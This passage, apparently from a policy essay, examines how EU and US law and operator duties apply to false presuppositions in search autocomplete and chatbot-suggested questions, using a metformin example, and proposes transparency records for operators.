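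Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) acknowledges that Google has stricter rules for features such as autocomplete than for ordinary results, partly because users may find the features' content more credible "because of how it is presented". This is in tension with Google's notice that predictions aren't assertions of fact.

The report nevertheless barely covers false suggestions. None of the 42 standard statements it uses to assess risks concerns a suggestion that contains a falsehood. The closest is the risk that content promoting "practices harmful to health" is available. Google mentions its ban on medically hazardous predictions but doesn't say how often it applies the ban or how many predictions get past it. Its removal figures count web addresses and items filtered from Discover, its personalized feed.

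Microsoft's reports have a similar gap. Under the EU's disinformation code, Microsoft (2026) describes how Bing filters suggestions but reports the number of violations as "N/A". It also argues that Bing isn't a traditional recommender system because it provides content only when users expressly request it. That is true enough of search results, but not of suggestions, because they appear before the user has finished asking.

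Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 states that Bing generally doesn't do "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users don't provide the outputs of Bing's search and AI systems. On that reading, an operator wouldn't have to count the model-written suggestions it removes. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the mirror defense, which holds that suggestions merely reflect what users have typed.

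The duty to assess new features in advance has some effect. Ferrari (2025), in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*, reports that Google submitted a special risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in the EU. An operator that introduces model-written suggestions might have to do the same, but outsiders may never see the assessment. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, complains that the details of the AI Overviews assessment are "mysterious".

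The European Ombudsman found that the Commission committed maladministration by applying a general presumption against disclosing one such risk report. She recommended that it examine the document individually and release as much as possible. Publication alone doesn't guarantee better assessments, though. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress between the first two rounds of reports in how operators deal with risks to elections and public debate.

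### Which chatbots the EU rules cover

On August 31, 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first chatbot to receive that classification (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The extra duties that come with the classification apply from January 2027.

It isn't clear whether the Digital Services Act's duties will cover all of ChatGPT's follow-up prompts. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU audience. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have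 to include in its risk assessment.

If that argument fails, the same false prompt could be covered when it follows a web search but not when the model answers without searching. The user might not notice the difference. A chatbot with fewer than 45 million EU users has none of these extra duties, however many false questions it suggests.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban sounds relevant, but all of its conditions have to be met:

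| Condition | The metformin question |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Probably met if a model wrote the question; doubtful for a simple list ranked by popularity |
| Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", techniques | Not met if the false presupposition is an accident |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to decide | Hard to prove from one line of text |
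| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Met if the patient stops her treatment because of the question |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Possible, since untreated diabetes is dangerous |

The second condition is the main obstacle. The distortion of behavior can be unintended, but the technique has to be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. When a model garbles a news story and its operator fails to notice, neither has such a purpose. A company that set up a chatbot to frighten diabetics away from metformin and into buying its herbal capsules would fit the condition much better.

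### Suggestions that sell something

That company would also be breaking consumer law, which is easier to apply because it doesn't require a manipulative purpose. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect what they buy. The overall presentation can be misleading even if each statement is literally correct, so a seller can't avoid the rule by presupposing a false claim instead of stating it. If an online shop's assistant suggests "How soon can these cinnamon capsules replace my metformin?", the shop has in effect claimed that the capsules can replace metformin.

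Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the directive fairly well suited to suggested queries. In 2013 the court held that a buying decision includes the decision to enter a shop. By analogy, it might also include the decision to click through to a product page. In 2015 the court held that a false statement to a single customer can breach the directive, even if the mistake was unintentional. A false follow-up prompt that a model wrote for one shopper could therefore be a breach.

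In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices under similar principles. It can act on implied claims as well as stated ones and doesn't have to prove intent. But the patient can't sue under that federal law herself.

These laws apply only when a business is promoting or selling something. A search engine that suggests the query "why is metformin banned" isn't promoting a product, even if it earns money from advertisements on the results page. The suggestion would be much closer to promotion if an advertiser had paid for it. This distinction may soon matter more for chatbots, since OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note.

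### Dividing the responsibility

The law covers only some false suggestions, but somebody may still be morally responsible for the rest. Suppose a supplement seller pays for thousands of fake searches for "metformin banned". Real users click on the resulting suggestion, and a language model that the search engine licenses from another company then rewrites it as "Why is metformin banned in the US?"

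The seller deserves most of the blame, because only the seller meant to deceive. But manipulators are hard to identify, and many false presuppositions have no manipulator behind them.

Users deserve very little blame for a false suggestion. One click hardly changes a ranking, and people who search for a rumor haven't agreed to publish it. Searching for a doubtful claim is often a sensible way to check it, so blaming people for doing so would discourage a good habit.

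The model's developer can train it not to invent premises and can tell customers how often it still does. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. But a developer whose customer runs the search engine may never see the suggested question and can't remove it. A company that both builds the model and runs the service, as Google and OpenAI do, has the responsibilities of both roles.

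The operator chose to display the question and profits from the service. It can also check the question, see how many people it reached and remove it for everyone. The philosophers Miller and Record hold search providers mainly responsible because they think responsibility depends on what each party can practicably do with the technology it has. Users can do little about a suggestion, but the provider can change the system. Miller and Record wrote in 2017, before models composed many suggestions, and their argument is stronger when the operator's own system chose the words.

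An operator can be responsible for preventing harm without being to blame for it. If it has good checks, it may deserve little blame when a new kind of attack succeeds, but it still has to remove the suggestion.

### Objections to holding the operator responsible

An operator can limit how much it has to check, because it decides how many suggestions to offer. It can start with medicines and other subjects where mistakes are dangerous, and offer nothing when it can't check. Few users would miss a fifth suggested question about metformin, for example. Still, no operator can check millions of suggestions, and if responsibility depends on what is practicable, this reduces the operator's responsibility for autocomplete on obscure subjects.

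Adults also have some responsibility for what they believe. A patient who stops a prescribed drug because of one line on a screen, without asking a doctor or pharmacist, has been careless. But this doesn't excuse the operator, since both can be careless. Expecting readers to check is also demanding, because they must first notice that the question contains a claim.

A more serious worry is that the duty would make a few companies the judges of what is true. Official sources can also be wrong. In March 2020, US health authorities were advising healthy people not to wear masks against COVID-19, and they reversed that advice in early April. A strict checker would have rejected "Why do masks help against COVID?" one week and accepted it a few weeks later. These problems are a good reason to limit the duty to presuppositions that reliable, dated sources clearly contradict, and to treat unsettled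 ones as unsettled. They are weaker grounds for having no duty, because the operator already chooses which questions to show people.

Heavy penalties for every mistake are hard to justify while no one has measured how false suggestions affect people who don't click on them. But the operator is best placed to measure that effect.

### Records that would make operators accountable

An operator can't investigate a complaint about a suggestion if it didn't keep a record of having displayed it. These records would let a regulator or auditor check what happened:

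| Record | What it should include | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | Exact wording, place on the page, dates, country, impressions and clicks | How many times users saw the false claim |
| Origin | Search log, template or model; any source pages; how many people typed the question before its first display | Whether the suggestion really reflected what people were asking |
| Checks | Each presupposition, the verdict, and the source with its date | Why the suggestion passed |
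| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity on a hand-labeled random sample, by subject and language | How much the filter misses and how much it wrongly blocks |
| Reports and removals | Times of the first report and the removal, the reason, and any close variations removed | How quickly the operator acted |

The number of removals means little without the number of times each suggestion was shown before it was removed. If a false suggestion is shown 50,000 times a day, it will have been shown 100,000 times if the operator removes it after two days, and three million times if the operator removes it after 60. A transparency report would count each case as one removal.

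Google and Microsoft already produce some of these figures for other features, so neither would need a new kind of statistic to report on suggestions. Google publishes the precision of its Discover filters, meaning the share of filtered items that broke its rules. That share was between 73% and 90% for racy, commercial, violent and profane content. Microsoft tracks error rates, including under-blocking and over-blocking, for the filters on what Bing users type.

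The records raise a privacy problem because health searches are sensitive. For autocomplete and PAA, the operator can store totals for each wording without recording who saw it, and leave out rare wordings that might identify someone. Follow-up prompts are harder to record safely because they can repeat details from a private conversation. An operator could keep a small random sample of these prompts, remove names and other identifying details, and show the sample only to auditors, regulators and approved researchers.

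Someone also has to be accountable for the figures. In its code, Ofcom asks every search service to name a person who must explain the service's decisions on illegal content to the company's most senior governing body. An operator could make the same person responsible for false suggestions.
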